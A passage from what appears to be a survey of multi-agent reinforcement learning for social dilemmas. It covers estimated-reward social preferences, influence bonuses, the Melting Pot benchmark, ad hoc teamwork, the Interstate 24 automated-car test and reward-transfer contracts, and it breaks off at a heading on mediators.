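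The estimates can enter learning in two places. One version adds the social preference to the agent's reward, which changes both the policy's objective and what the critic learns to predict. The other leaves the reward and the critic alone and changes how strongly each action is reinforced. With benevolence, the weight on agent i's action becomes

(agent i's own advantage) + w·(average advantage of the others, as agent i estimates it)

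An action gains credit if the other agents then do better than agent i's critic expected.

The reward version can also include a look-ahead, which adds the value that agent i's critic assigns to agent j's position. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned the river appears badly off even though apples are about to grow.

### Results with true and estimated rewards

Mohamed and colleagues used three games. In Escape Room, three of five agents have to pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 each, and every agent at the door then earns 10. The highest possible total reward is 17. They ran Clean Up with five agents and Commons Harvest with seven, including a beam that takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. All agents used PPO. The researchers chose settings on three seeds (two for some runs), then trained each choice from scratch on eight new seeds to guard against picking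 settings that were just lucky.

In Escape Room, agents without a social preference never learned to pull the lever reliably. Agents using true rewards reached the full 17 with either benevolence or inequity aversion. Agents using estimated rewards also reached 17 with inequity aversion in the reward, but 15.7 with benevolence in the policy update.

The next table gives mean returns for the other two games, using the settings that produced the best collective return in tuning. "Weighted sum" is Mohamed and colleagues' version of social value orientation, which adds the agent's own reward and the others' rewards in a fixed ratio.

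| Preference and source of others' rewards | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: poorest agent | Harvest: total | Harvest: poorest agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolence, estimates in policy update | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Benevolence, estimates in reward | 1,512 | 0 | −1,604 | −522 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
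| Inequity aversion, estimates in reward with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, true rewards | 1,405 | 5 | 744 | 3 |
| Weighted sum, estimates in policy update | 1,205 | 84 | 213 | 24 |

In Clean Up, agents sustained cooperation using only estimates of each other's rewards. They earned more than inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards, but only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead. Mohamed and colleagues report that the look-ahead doubled those agents' return, so without it they would have earned roughly 680, less than the 964 earned with true rewards. The look-ahead therefore probably explains the advantage, though the full-view results include no agents with both true rewards and a look-ahead.

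In Commons Harvest, benevolent agents using estimated rewards doubled the return of selfish agents and ate their apples about four times later on average, but fell well short of the return of 657 that agents achieved with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the reward model was weak in this game because it relied on image features that the policy had learned for other purposes, and because the beam's large penalty dominated its training.

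Some of the gain in Harvest may be unrelated to concern for others. A control that only rescaled each agent's own reward reached 302 and left the poorest agent with 31, more than any social preference did.

### Who does the cleaning

The most productive benevolent agents in Clean Up divided the work unevenly. With true rewards they collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent earned nothing and two agents did 96% of the cleaning. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. Benevolence does little to prevent this, because an agent that values the others' apples has a reason to keep cleaning even if it never eats.

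Harvest was just as lopsided. With true rewards and benevolence, one of the seven agents took about 560 of the 657 apples.

McKee and colleagues had found the same problem with their 90° agents. Most of the agents worked for the group while a few collected the rewards. On a scale where 1 means equal returns, these populations scored 0.41 in Clean Up and 0.29 in Harvest.

Agents using inequity aversion with estimates and the look-ahead shared the work much more evenly. Each agent ate about a fifth of the apples, and the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal split. The total was only 12% below the 1,530.

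How fairly benevolent agents behaved depended on where they used their estimates of others' rewards. Agents with estimates in the reward also left their poorest agent with nothing, while those with estimates in the policy update left it with 83. Mohamed and colleagues did not test true rewards in the policy update, so these results do not show that hiding rewards makes agents fairer.

In Escape Room, at least one agent has to take a penalty in every episode, so agents can share the penalties only by taking turns. Mohamed and colleagues added a record of each agent's estimated past returns and reduced the gains of agents that had been ahead. With inequity aversion, the worst-off agent's average return rose from −1 to 1.27, but the total fell from about 17 to 13.1.

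The agents had learned to share the lever but not to coordinate when each would pull it. Each agent pulled it on the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If five agents choose independently at that rate, exactly three pull 18% of the time, which is what the researchers observed. Giving the agents a shared record of true returns barely helped, so they seem to have lacked a way to agree on whose turn it was.

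### A smaller view and different values

In the main experiments, every agent saw the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues then limited each agent's view to 15 by 15 squares and retuned the agents. In Clean Up, benevolent agents that used estimated rewards in the policy update still collected about 1,280 apples. Those that used true rewards collected about 1,900, but the poorest agent again got nothing. Adding memory raised the totals to 1,725 and 2,196, respectively.

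With inequity aversion, the return of agents without memory fell to zero. Their reward estimates were still accurate, with a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The look-ahead caused the failure, because it required each critic to estimate the value of parts of the map that it had not been trained to evaluate from that position. Removing the look-ahead raised the return from 0 to 111, and adding it to agents with true rewards lowered their return from 573 to 0.

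With a smaller view, the method also requires sharing every agent's observations during training. An agent that sees the whole map could in principle reconstruct what another agent sees, but one with a small window can't. For separately owned cars, this could mean sharing camera footage, which owners may be as reluctant to reveal as their rewards.

In another test, two of the five Clean Up agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. The poorest agent still did better with estimated rewards than with true ones, scoring 101 against 1 with benevolence and 224 against 117 with inequity aversion. The high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others with either estimated or true rewards. The agents that could see the difference in value hardly acted on it, so the test cannot show what is lost by not seeing it.

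The answer is clearer in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When agent 1's payoffs were multiplied by 10, a common reward trained agent 1 to defect. With self-reference, agent 1 would value agent 2's benefit at 30 against its own cost of 10, and agent 2 would value agent 1's benefit at 3 against its own cost of 1. Both would learn to cooperate, for a total of 33 instead of the possible 40. The lower total is a loss only if agent 1's larger numbers reflect a real difference in value.

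Self-reference, in which an agent estimates others' rewards from its own, fails when agents are rewarded for different kinds of events. For example, an agent that has never been rewarded for delivering a parcel cannot estimate what a delivery is worth to another agent.

### Rewarding influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do without any estimate of the others' rewards. They reward an agent for changing what other agents do. Agent k's bonus is the sum over the other agents j of

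KL[ P(j's action, given k's action) ‖ P(j's action, averaged over what k might have done) ]

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose agent k stands still half the time, and agent j cleans with probability 0.9 if k stands still and 0.1 if k moves. Agent j's average probability of cleaning is 0.5, so the bonus is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. If neither agent's choice affects the other's, as in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the bonus is zero and the slope stays at −1.

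The first version needed access to the other agents' policies. In a later version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions by watching them, and received the bonus only for influencing agents it could see. This requires less information than self-reference does, because an agent never receives the others' observations.

Rewarding agents for influence raised the collective reward in both Clean Up and Harvest. In one Clean Up run, the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, so other agents could tell from its movements when apples were available. Jaques and colleagues report higher returns than Hughes and colleagues had achieved with inequity aversion. They show results for the best settings over five seeds and describe no separate held-out runs, so the size of the gain is less certain than in Mohamed and colleagues' experiments.

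*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the bonus does not depend on whether the influence helps anyone. An agent that drives others away from the orchard with its beam could earn as much as one that guides them to apples. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative.

They argue that the risk is smaller when agents influence each other only through messages, because a listener trained on its own reward can ignore messages that don't help it. In Clean Up, the agents that were most influenced by messages also tended to earn more reward (a correlation of 0.67). This protection depends on the agents interacting repeatedly, so that a speaker that lies loses its influence.

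### Fairness between unequal agents

Comparing rewards directly can backfire when agents have different opportunities. Demir and colleagues tested this in a ten-agent Harvest game where five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving, apparently because the penalties for falling behind were so large. With a 45° social value orientation, they used their beams mainly on the high-reward agents, which narrowed the gap.

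Demir and colleagues combine the rescaling described earlier with adjustable weights, so that a designer can give more influential agents a stronger social preference. This remedy removed the targeted attacks and made harvesting more sustainable.

These agents need less information than agents in the original methods. Each one reads the rescaled reward levels of the agents it can see, which also pass on older estimates of the levels of agents it can't see. But each agent still relies on the others to report their levels honestly, and rescaling doesn't make it any harder to understate them.

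Self-reference might solve part of this problem without any reports. A low-reward agent would value everyone's apples at 0.5, so two agents that had eaten the same number would look equal to it. Self-reference would not help where agents differ in ability, as in Demir and colleagues' version of Harvest, where half the agents have a wider beam. Two agents can earn the same reward per apple there but have very different chances of getting one.

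## What happens when jointly trained agents meet agents that nobody controls?

In most experiments so far, researchers trained a group of agents together and then tested the same group. Good results in such a test are weak evidence that the agents would do well with unfamiliar agents, because agents that train together adapt to each other's habits. If agent 3 always cleans the river, the other six learn to stay in the orchard, and they may fail in a group without agent 3.

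Cooperative agents can also be exploited. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents with a common reward learn to cooperate every time and earn 3 each. If one of them later meets a defector, it earns 0 and the defector earns 4. The cooperator's policy is fixed after training, so it keeps cooperating.

### Testing agents among strangers

Melting Pot was the first large benchmark built mainly to measure how learning agents cope with unfamiliar partners. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, describe more than 80 test scenarios across 21 games. A test works as follows:

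1. A researcher trains a "focal population" of agents in one of the games, using any method.
2. The benchmark supplies a "background population" of other agents, which its designers trained to behave in a particular way, such as never cleaning the river. The focal agents never meet them during training.
3. Focal and background agents play together, and the focal agents don't learn during the test.
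4. The score is the average return of the focal agents alone.

The benchmark draws the focal agents at random from their population, so their designer can't choose which ones take part or assign them roles.

Leibo and colleagues tested two versions of each of three learning algorithms. The selfish version was trained on individual rewards, and the "prosocial" version was trained on a common reward, the group's average. The table gives average returns for V-MPO, the algorithm with the best overall score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, agents collect tokens that determine how they play when they meet, and the payoffs are those of the running example.

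| Game and outsiders | Focal agents | Selfish | Prosocial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harvest, open: none | 16 of 16 | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Harvest, open: 2 over-harvesters | 14 of 16 | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Harvest, open: 6 over-harvesters | 10 of 16 | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Clean Up: none | 7 of 7 | 0 | 188.6 |
| Clean Up: 3 free-riders | 4 of 7 | 0 | 28.4 |
| Clean Up: 4 that nearly always clean | 3 of 7 | 280.5 | 354.5 |
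| Prisoner's Dilemma: none | 8 of 8 | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: 2 defectors | 6 of 8 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: 7 cooperators | 1 of 8 | 21.3 | 6.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: 7 reciprocators | 1 of 8 | 33.3 | 10.1 |
| Stag Hunt: 7 that hunt hare | 1 of 8 | 20.8 | 3.7 |

With no outsiders, the common reward clearly helped in Harvest, Clean Up and the Prisoner's Dilemma. A few defectors removed most of that advantage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two defectors among eight agents cut the prosocial agents' return by two-thirds, to slightly less than selfish agents earned alongside the same defectors. In Clean Up, three free-riders cut the prosocial agents' return by 85%, although selfish agents still did worse because they never cleaned.

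Leibo and colleagues trained each algorithm only once per game, so small differences such as 6.2 against 7.0 mean little. But the other two algorithms also lost most of their advantage to defectors, and prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones over the whole suite. Leibo and colleagues attribute part of this to the agents learning only to cooperate during training, which left them open to exploitation.

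### What the score rewards

The score doesn't count what focal agents do for outsiders, so exploiting a cooperator counts as a success. A selfish agent among seven cooperators earned more than three times as much as a prosocial one. The game's rules widen this gap because the agent with the lower payoff in an encounter drops out for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. A defector that beats a cooperator stays in play and can look for another one to exploit.

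Defecting brought higher returns even against reciprocators, which cooperate until partners have defected against them twice and then defect against everyone. A visitor can therefore defect up to 14 times before all seven reciprocators stop cooperating. When the reciprocators stopped cooperating after a single defection, the selfish agent's return fell from 33.3 to 24.1, still far above the prosocial agent's 9.1.

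Leibo and colleagues also found that the outsiders earned higher returns on average alongside prosocial agents. A designer who cares about everyone in the environment might therefore prefer a prosocial agent even if it scores lower. That argument doesn't work for Harvest, where a stripped patch provides no food for anyone.

Another test, without outsiders, fills every place with copies of a single trained agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved like it. In Clean Up, the return of the prosocial V-MPO agents fell from 188.6 to 13.5, which suggests that they had specialised in different jobs. In open Harvest, where every agent has the same job, the return stayed at about 66.

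### Later versions and a contest

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 games and 250 scenarios, with three training runs per game. Prosocial agents again scored lower overall. They did best in several social dilemmas, including Clean Up, the open and partnership layouts of Harvest, and the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt games. In 2021, prosocial agents had mostly done worse than selfish ones when they met outsiders in those last two games. The algorithms and scenarios had both changed, so it is unclear why the results differ.

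The overall rankings also depend on how the benchmark combines scores from different games. It rescales returns so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1, with random agents and agents trained directly on the test scenario included as reference points. In Coins, random agents do so badly that every trained agent appears successful, but Agapiou and colleagues watched them play and found that none of the trained agents had learned to cooperate.

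*Melting Pot Contest*, by Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, describes a 2023 competition in which researchers submitted agents to face unfamiliar partners. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final round used 51 scenarios they had not seen.

The winning entry reportedly used hand-written policies tailored to particular games. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model to estimate each entry's cooperative abilities from its successes and failures and from labels for the abilities each scenario required. The top entries were more likely to do well where no cooperative ability was needed, and some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better at cooperating. These estimates depend on the labels, which Tešić and colleagues say need refining. Still, a high score in the contest is weak evidence that an agent had learned to cooperate with strangers.

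*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor, the Concordia Contest, which applies the same idea to language-model agents.

### Why one defector can matter so much

How much damage outsiders do depends heavily on the game's rules. Guo and colleagues found large differences between games in their Schelling diagrams for SocialJax.

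In the open layout of Harvest, a single defector severely reduces everyone else's return because it eats the apples that cooperators leave in each patch, including the last one. The patch then cannot recover, however much restraint the others show. The cooperators also tend to hold back when apples are scarce, so they eat even less as the defector clears the map.

In the closed layout, the group can withstand one defector because the apples are in two separate rooms. After stripping one room, the defector has to find the entrance to the other with its limited view of the map. The walls slow the damage but don't prevent it, and Guo and colleagues found severe harm with more than one defector.

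Walls can also remove the need for a common reward. In Melting Pot's closed layout, an agent can guard the entrance to a room and keep its future apples, so even a selfish agent has a reason not to strip the room of apples. Selfish V-MPO agents earned 99.4 there without outsiders and 91.4 when six of the sixteen agents were outsiders. Prosocial agents, which shared rewards, earned only 26.1 and 16.3 in the same two conditions.

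In Clean Up, apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate. After the first 50 steps, each step has a 0.5 probability of polluting a new river tile. If each of k cooperators clears c tiles per step on average, they keep up with the pollution only if k·c is at least 0.5. If each cleared one tile every four to six steps, three cooperators would keep up but two would not.

That threshold depends on the agents as well as the river. Willis and colleagues note that pollution builds up faster than one agent can clean it, but Leibo and colleagues say that two cleaners are usually the most efficient number in Melting Pot's version. The SocialJax cooperators learned in a group that had to both clean and harvest, so three of them may clean no more than two full-time cleaners would.

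Free-riders in Clean Up eat apples but don't stop new ones from growing, so three reliable cleaners could in principle support four free-riders. The large drop in Melting Pot may partly reflect the random choice of focal agents. If only a few agents in a population have learned to clean, a random selection of four may not include enough of them.

### Training part of a team

One remedy is to train agents alongside partners that the designer doesn't control. Research on "ad hoc teamwork" usually considers a single agent joining an unfamiliar team. Many methods assume that this agent sees the full state and its teammates' actions. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) drops both assumptions and has the agent infer the team's task and behaviour from its own observations, using a library of possible models.

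Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, extend the problem to a designer that controls several members of a team. Let C be the set of controlled agents and U the set of uncontrolled ones. At the start of each episode, a random procedure picks a team of M agents, with N from C and the other M − N from U. At least one is controlled. The designer chooses the parameters θ of the controlled agents' policies to maximise

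the average, over teams drawn from C and U, of r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

where r(t) is the team's common reward at step t. If N is always 1, this is ordinary ad hoc teamwork. If all M agents are controlled, it is the usual training of a complete team.

A small game shows why the designer can't just train one agent and copy it. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Each uncontrolled agent chooses 1 with probability 1/3.

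With one controlled agent, the team wins 4/9 of the time whatever that agent does. If it chooses 1, both others must choose 0, which has probability (2/3)² = 4/9. If it chooses 0, exactly one of the others must choose 1, which has probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The agent therefore has nothing to learn and might end up always choosing 1, in which case a team with two copies of it would never win, because both would choose 1.

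Two identical, independent copies do best by each choosing 1 with probability 1/3, which again wins 4/9 of the time. If the designer trains the two agents together, one can always choose 1 and the other always 0. They then win whenever the uncontrolled agent chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

### Learning to recognise teammates

Wang and colleagues' algorithm, policy optimisation with agent modelling (POAM), trains agents to work out what kind of teammates they have:

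1. An encoder network turns an agent's own history of observations and actions into a list of numbers that summarises its teammates.
2. During training, two further networks try to predict the teammates' observations and actions from this summary. Their errors train the encoder.
3. The agent's policy and critic receive the summary together with the agent's own observations.
4. The critic learns from the experience of all the agents, including uncontrolled ones. The policy learns only from the controlled agents' experience.

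After training, each agent needs only its own history. But the trainer must be able to record the observations and actions of agents it doesn't control, which a competitor may be unwilling to share.

Wang and colleagues tested POAM on a task in which three predators chase prey and on four StarCraft battles. The uncontrolled agents came from five teams, each trained with a different algorithm, such as VDN, QMIX or MAPPO. The researchers checked that these teams had learned incompatible ways of cooperating.

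POAM reached the highest final return in three of the five tasks. In the other two, it learned faster than a version without the teammate summary but ended at about the same return. Copies of an agent that had trained as the only controlled member worked on only some tasks, as did agents trained only with their own team.

The agents then met teammates from new training runs of the same five algorithms. Returns fell both with and without the summary, but POAM did significantly better in three tasks and slightly better in the other two. This is good evidence that modelling teammates helps with unfamiliar ones. But the unfamiliar teammates were fairly similar to those in training, differing mainly in random seed.

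These experiments did not include a social dilemma. The team shared one reward, so an uncontrolled agent might be hard to work with but had no reason to exploit the others. In a dilemma, the designer also has to choose whose rewards to add up. When a controlled agent meets an outsider in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an objective that counts both payoffs has a slope of +2, so the agent cooperates and the outsider can exploit it. If the objective counts only the controlled agent's payoff, the slope is −1 and the agent defects.

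### How large a share is enough?

The seven-agent game gives a simple estimate. A cooperator gives up 1 and provides 3 for the other six to split. Suppose one party controls k agents, all of which cooperate, and every outsider defects:

| Controlled agents | Each controlled agent earns | Each outsider earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | – |

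If nobody cooperates, everyone earns 1. As with the separate teams discussed earlier, the controlled agents therefore gain from cooperating only if there are at least four of them. In general, with n agents, cost c and benefit b, the requirement is

(k − 1)·b/(n − 1) > c

With these payoffs, the party has to control a little over a third of a large group, such as 35 agents out of 100. Even then, each outsider earns about twice as much as each controlled agent (2.06 against 1.03), so other designers have no incentive to make their agents cooperate.

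Real games can need a much smaller or much larger share of cooperators. Three cooperators out of seven are enough to get apples growing in Clean Up. In open Harvest, the best prosocial agents in Melting Pot did better than selfish ones when they made up 14 of the 16 agents, but not when they made up 10. With A3C, another of the algorithms, two outsiders were enough to remove almost the whole advantage, leaving returns of 16.4 for prosocial agents and 16.1 for selfish ones. Probably no single share works across games, because the share needed depends on whether outsiders can destroy the source of the benefit or only take a portion of it.

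These comparisons may overstate the share needed, because the cooperators had never trained with defectors. Retraining the controlled agents for each number of outsiders would give a better estimate.

### What a common reward does not teach

Du and colleagues argue that an agent among strangers has to reciprocate with cooperative partners and resist exploitation. It also needs to judge which agents it can trust and adapt to unfamiliar conventions. A common reward gives an agent little reason to learn to resist exploitation, and can even train it not to resist.

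Suppose agent 1 plays ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an outsider that always defects. Agent 1 could always cooperate or play tit-for-tat, which against this opponent means cooperating only in the first round.

| Agent 1's policy | Agent 1 earns | Outsider earns | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 13 | 22 |

Tit-for-tat protects agent 1, but a reward that counts both agents' payoffs favours cooperating with the defector for all ten rounds. Adding defectors to training would therefore not help if the common reward included their payoffs. Retaliation raises the total only if it leads the outsider to cooperate later, which can't happen if the outsider's policy never responds to agent 1's actions.

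If both agents are trained on a common reward, the problem does not show up during training. A pair of unconditional cooperators and a pair of tit-for-tat players each earn a total of 60, so training does not favour tit-for-tat.

A designer could instead reward its agents only for what the controlled group earns. Radke and colleagues gave agents this kind of team reward, and the agents defected against outsiders when the partner's gain from cooperation was small. Defecting prevents exploitation, but it can also prevent cooperation with outsiders that would have reciprocated. To cooperate with those outsiders, an agent must be able to distinguish them from defectors and have a reason to treat them differently, such as the prospect of meeting them again.

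Agents can learn to make these distinctions only if they meet enough kinds of partner in training. Du and colleagues describe methods that classify a new partner by its past actions and choose a suitable response. OPRE, one of the three algorithms in Melting Pot, is based on this idea, but it came second in the 2021 version and last in the 2022 version. It trained only with its own population, so it may have met too few kinds of behaviour.

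A trainer that controls every agent in a simulator can add variety by training free-riders, defectors and reciprocators as practice partners. Melting Pot's designers built their background populations similarly, but reserved them for testing. Practice partners can't cover everything that other owners' agents might do. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, even teammates from a new training run of a familiar algorithm lowered the returns.

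## Where can one party observe and control every agent, and what can separate owners do instead?

Full control is easiest where all the agents have one owner. A company that runs a warehouse can set every robot's reward, train the robots together and install the resulting policies. If the robots block each other because the company rewards each one only for its own deliveries, it can remove that dilemma by changing the rewards. A city has the same control over its traffic lights, but not over the cars that pass them.

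Even when one party owns all the agents, they usually learn in a simulator, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* lists the gap between simulated and real traffic among the problems that still hinder deployment.

Some systems have still reached public roads. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes one on Interstate 24, a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee, where agents set variable speed limits that can warn drivers of slow traffic ahead. One road operator runs all the signs, so it can give the agents a common reward without anyone else's agreement. But drivers decide how far to obey the signs, so the researchers assessed the warnings from the drivers' perspective, using 276 cameras that track individual vehicles along 4.2 miles of the road.

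### One hundred automated cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, a research consortium called CIRCLES drove 100 partly automated cars on the same motorway to smooth out stop-and-go waves. These jams have no visible cause. They arise from the way people drive, as one driver brakes and those behind brake harder. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe how the system worked:

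1. A central program on a server, the Speed Planner, estimated traffic speeds along the road.
2. It sent a target speed to each test car over the mobile phone network.
3. A controller in the car combined this target with what the car's own sensors detected, and adjusted the car's speed.

| Who or what | What it observed | What it controlled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed Planner | Average speeds on half-mile sections, about three minutes old, and each test car's speed and position every second | Target speeds for the test cars |
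| Controller in each car | The car's own speed and, in some models, the distance to the car ahead | Acceleration, or the settings of the cruise control |
| Roadside cameras | The path of nearly every vehicle over 4.2 miles | Nothing |
| Other drivers | The road around them | All the other vehicles |

The planner was central, but it had neither full observability nor full control. It did not use the cameras' data. Its data on other traffic came from a commercial provider and took three minutes to arrive, during which a car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers 1.5 miles. The planner also had to correct for this delay.

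The researchers lacked full control even within the test fleet. The cars came from Nissan, Cadillac and Toyota, and trade secrets and design differences ruled out a uniform interface. The researchers could command the Toyotas' acceleration directly, but could only change the cruise-control settings on the Nissans and Cadillacs. These limits remained even though all three manufacturers had staff among the researchers.

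Some of the controllers were trained with reinforcement learning. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes training in a one-lane simulator, where a lead vehicle replayed a real drive from Interstate 24. One automated car followed it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. The automated car had to absorb the leader's changes of speed so that the cars behind it used less energy. Its objective therefore included benefits to drivers whose behaviour the trainer could not set, as a cooperating agent's would.

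The test ran during the morning rush hour on five days. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the team tried several controllers, some built from mathematical models and others with AI. The cameras record more than 150,000 vehicles a day, so the test cars were a small minority. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* describes the test as the largest mobile traffic-control experiment to date. The researchers also used a traffic simulation in their evaluation, which helps because they can't rerun the same rush hour without the test cars.

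The clearest measured effect comes from a trial in the same test, described in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023), in which one automated car reduced swings in speed in dense traffic. This is encouraging for partial control, since one car can influence many drivers behind it. But the car's controller worked locally, so the trial doesn't measure what the central planner added. That is also hard to work out from the test as a whole, because it ran for five mornings with several controllers, which leaves few comparable days.

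### Why would separate owners join?

The consortium could choose an objective for all 100 cars because it ran them. Ordinary buyers choose their own cars, and Lee and colleagues note that commercial driving aids are mostly designed for safety and the driver's comfort, not for efficient traffic. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) adds that a designer can write the reward of a self-driving car but not the reward of the person using it. A passenger who dislikes how a cooperative car drives can switch it off or buy another.

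The seven-agent game from earlier sections shows why getting every agent to join an agreement is a separate problem. Suppose the agents are seven countries that fish the same waters and cooperate by holding back their fleets. Each earns 3 if all hold back and 1 if none do. If six sign an agreement to hold back and the seventh stays out, the six earn 2.5 each and the seventh earns 4. The seventh earns more by staying out, and the other six still earn more than they would with no agreement. Every country can reason this way, so the agreement may never include all seven.

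The countries would also have to agree on how much weight to give each country's catch. These weights can determine who makes the sacrifice, as in the earlier example with payoffs on different scales, so each country has a reason to argue that its own catch should count for more.

Separate owners also need a way to enforce their agreements, and Willis and colleagues describe several. Owners may keep their promises to protect a valuable reputation. People and companies can sign legal contracts and enforce them in court. Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, make payments automatically when set conditions hold. Agents could also submit programs that play on their behalf and can inspect or simulate one another before acting. All of these methods depend on good information. For example, a smart contract can fine a boat's owner for overfishing only if it receives an accurate report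 of the catch.

Researchers have tested four voluntary substitutes for a common reward. Each lets owners keep something that a central trainer would take over, but each still needs some shared arrangement:

| Substitute | What owners keep | What is still necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal contracts | Their own policies, and the right to refuse | Transferable reward, a reliable record of who did what, and enforcement |
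| A mediator | Their own rewards, and the choice of whether to join | A trusted party that acts for its members |
| Traded reward shares | The choice of how much to share | Transferable reward, and trades that neither side can undo alone |
| Learned sharing | Control over their own shares, with no central party | Transferable reward, and honest reports of rewards |

### Contracts that pay for actions

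Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, add a negotiation before the game starts:

1. One agent proposes a contract, which is a rule for moving reward between agents depending on the state and everyone's actions. The payments always sum to zero.
2. Every other agent accepts or rejects it. A single rejection cancels the contract.
3. If all accept, they play the game with the payments added to their rewards. Otherwise they play the original game.

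In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the contract could require a defector to pay θ to the other agent. Agent 1 then gains 1 by defecting but pays θ, so the slope of its expected reward in p1 changes from −1 to θ − 1. Any fine above 1 makes cooperation dominant. Both agents should accept, because they earn 3 each under the contract and 1 each without it. The contract commits them only to paying the fine, so either can still defect.

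Payments also make possible some agreements that promises alone would not. An agent in Clean Up has no reason to sign a contract that obliges it to clean while others eat, but it may sign if the others pay it for each piece of waste it removes. The agents have to commit to these payments in advance. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that letting agents reward each other during the game, without such a commitment, does not change its Nash equilibria.

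Their main theorem covers Markov games in which every agent sees the full state. If the agents can write a rich enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent can gain by changing its policy in any state, including states that the agents never reach. This rules out empty threats, such as threatening not to clean even under a contract that makes cleaning worthwhile.

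The theorem doesn't guarantee a fair division. The proposer can keep the entire gain by offering terms that leave the others no better off than without a contract. In the seven-agent game, the highest total is 21, and each agent earns 1 without a contract. A proposer could therefore charge the other six a signing fee of 2 each, which leaves them with 1 each and gives the proposer 15. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that a designer could limit the payments to make the result fairer, though this might lower the total. Letting several agents propose contracts doesn't solve the problem, because the equilibria may then no longer be optimal.

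The rule that one rejection cancels the whole contract prevents free-riding, because a country that refuses to sign falls back to 1 and can no longer earn 4 while the other six hold back. But countries have to believe the rule will hold. After a refusal, the remaining six would gain by signing a new contract among themselves, and a country that expects them to do so will refuse. The model rules out a second contract by allowing only one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

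### How well agents learn to use contracts

The experiments covered groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, with five runs of each condition. The researchers chose a simple type of contract for each game by hand, and the agents negotiated one number in it. In Clean Up, the number was the amount, up to 0.2, that the other agents jointly paid an agent for removing a piece of waste. In Harvest, it was the fine for eating an apple where few other apples were growing.

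A traffic game called Emergency Merge is closer to the problem of separate owners. An ambulance approaches a merge behind several slower cars. It loses 100 reward per step until it gets through, while each car loses only 1, so the cars hurry to the merge and hold the ambulance up. The ambulance can offer a contract that transfers reward to cars according to how far behind it they are when it merges. Agents with these contracts did much better than agents trained separately, and about as well as a central controller trained on the total reward.

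Standard training with contracts also worked in the simplest games, but it struggled in larger groups in Clean Up and Harvest. Early in training the agents don't yet know how to respond to a contract, so they may reject a good one or settle on a poor one. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore imposed random contracts for the first nine-tenths of training, so that the agents learned how to play under each. They then froze this behaviour and trained the agents only to propose, accept and reject contracts.

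With this method, agents in Clean Up, Harvest and Emergency Merge earned at least as much as the central controller in every case except two-agent Harvest. There, separately trained agents did best, because two agents on a large map hardly interfere with each other. Contracts often beat the controller by a wide margin. But the controller had to choose among all joint actions and probably had not learned to do this well, so the results do not show that contracts are better in principle.

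Two details make the results for larger groups less convincing. First, the second phase counted the votes of only two of the other agents, to help the agents explore. If each agent accepts with probability 0.5, a proposal passes 25% of the time with two votes but less than 1% of the time with seven, so this largely removed the veto during training. Second, in the eight-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, the stated payoffs total 64 if all cooperate and 63 if only one does, so a high total is weak evidence that the whole group cooperated.

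The method also assumes perfect enforcement. The environment makes the payments automatically, so no agent can break a contract or dispute what happened. The method further assumes that agents can afford to pay. The theorem allows transfers of up to the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 times that reward if γ is 0.99.

### Mediators that act for those who opt in

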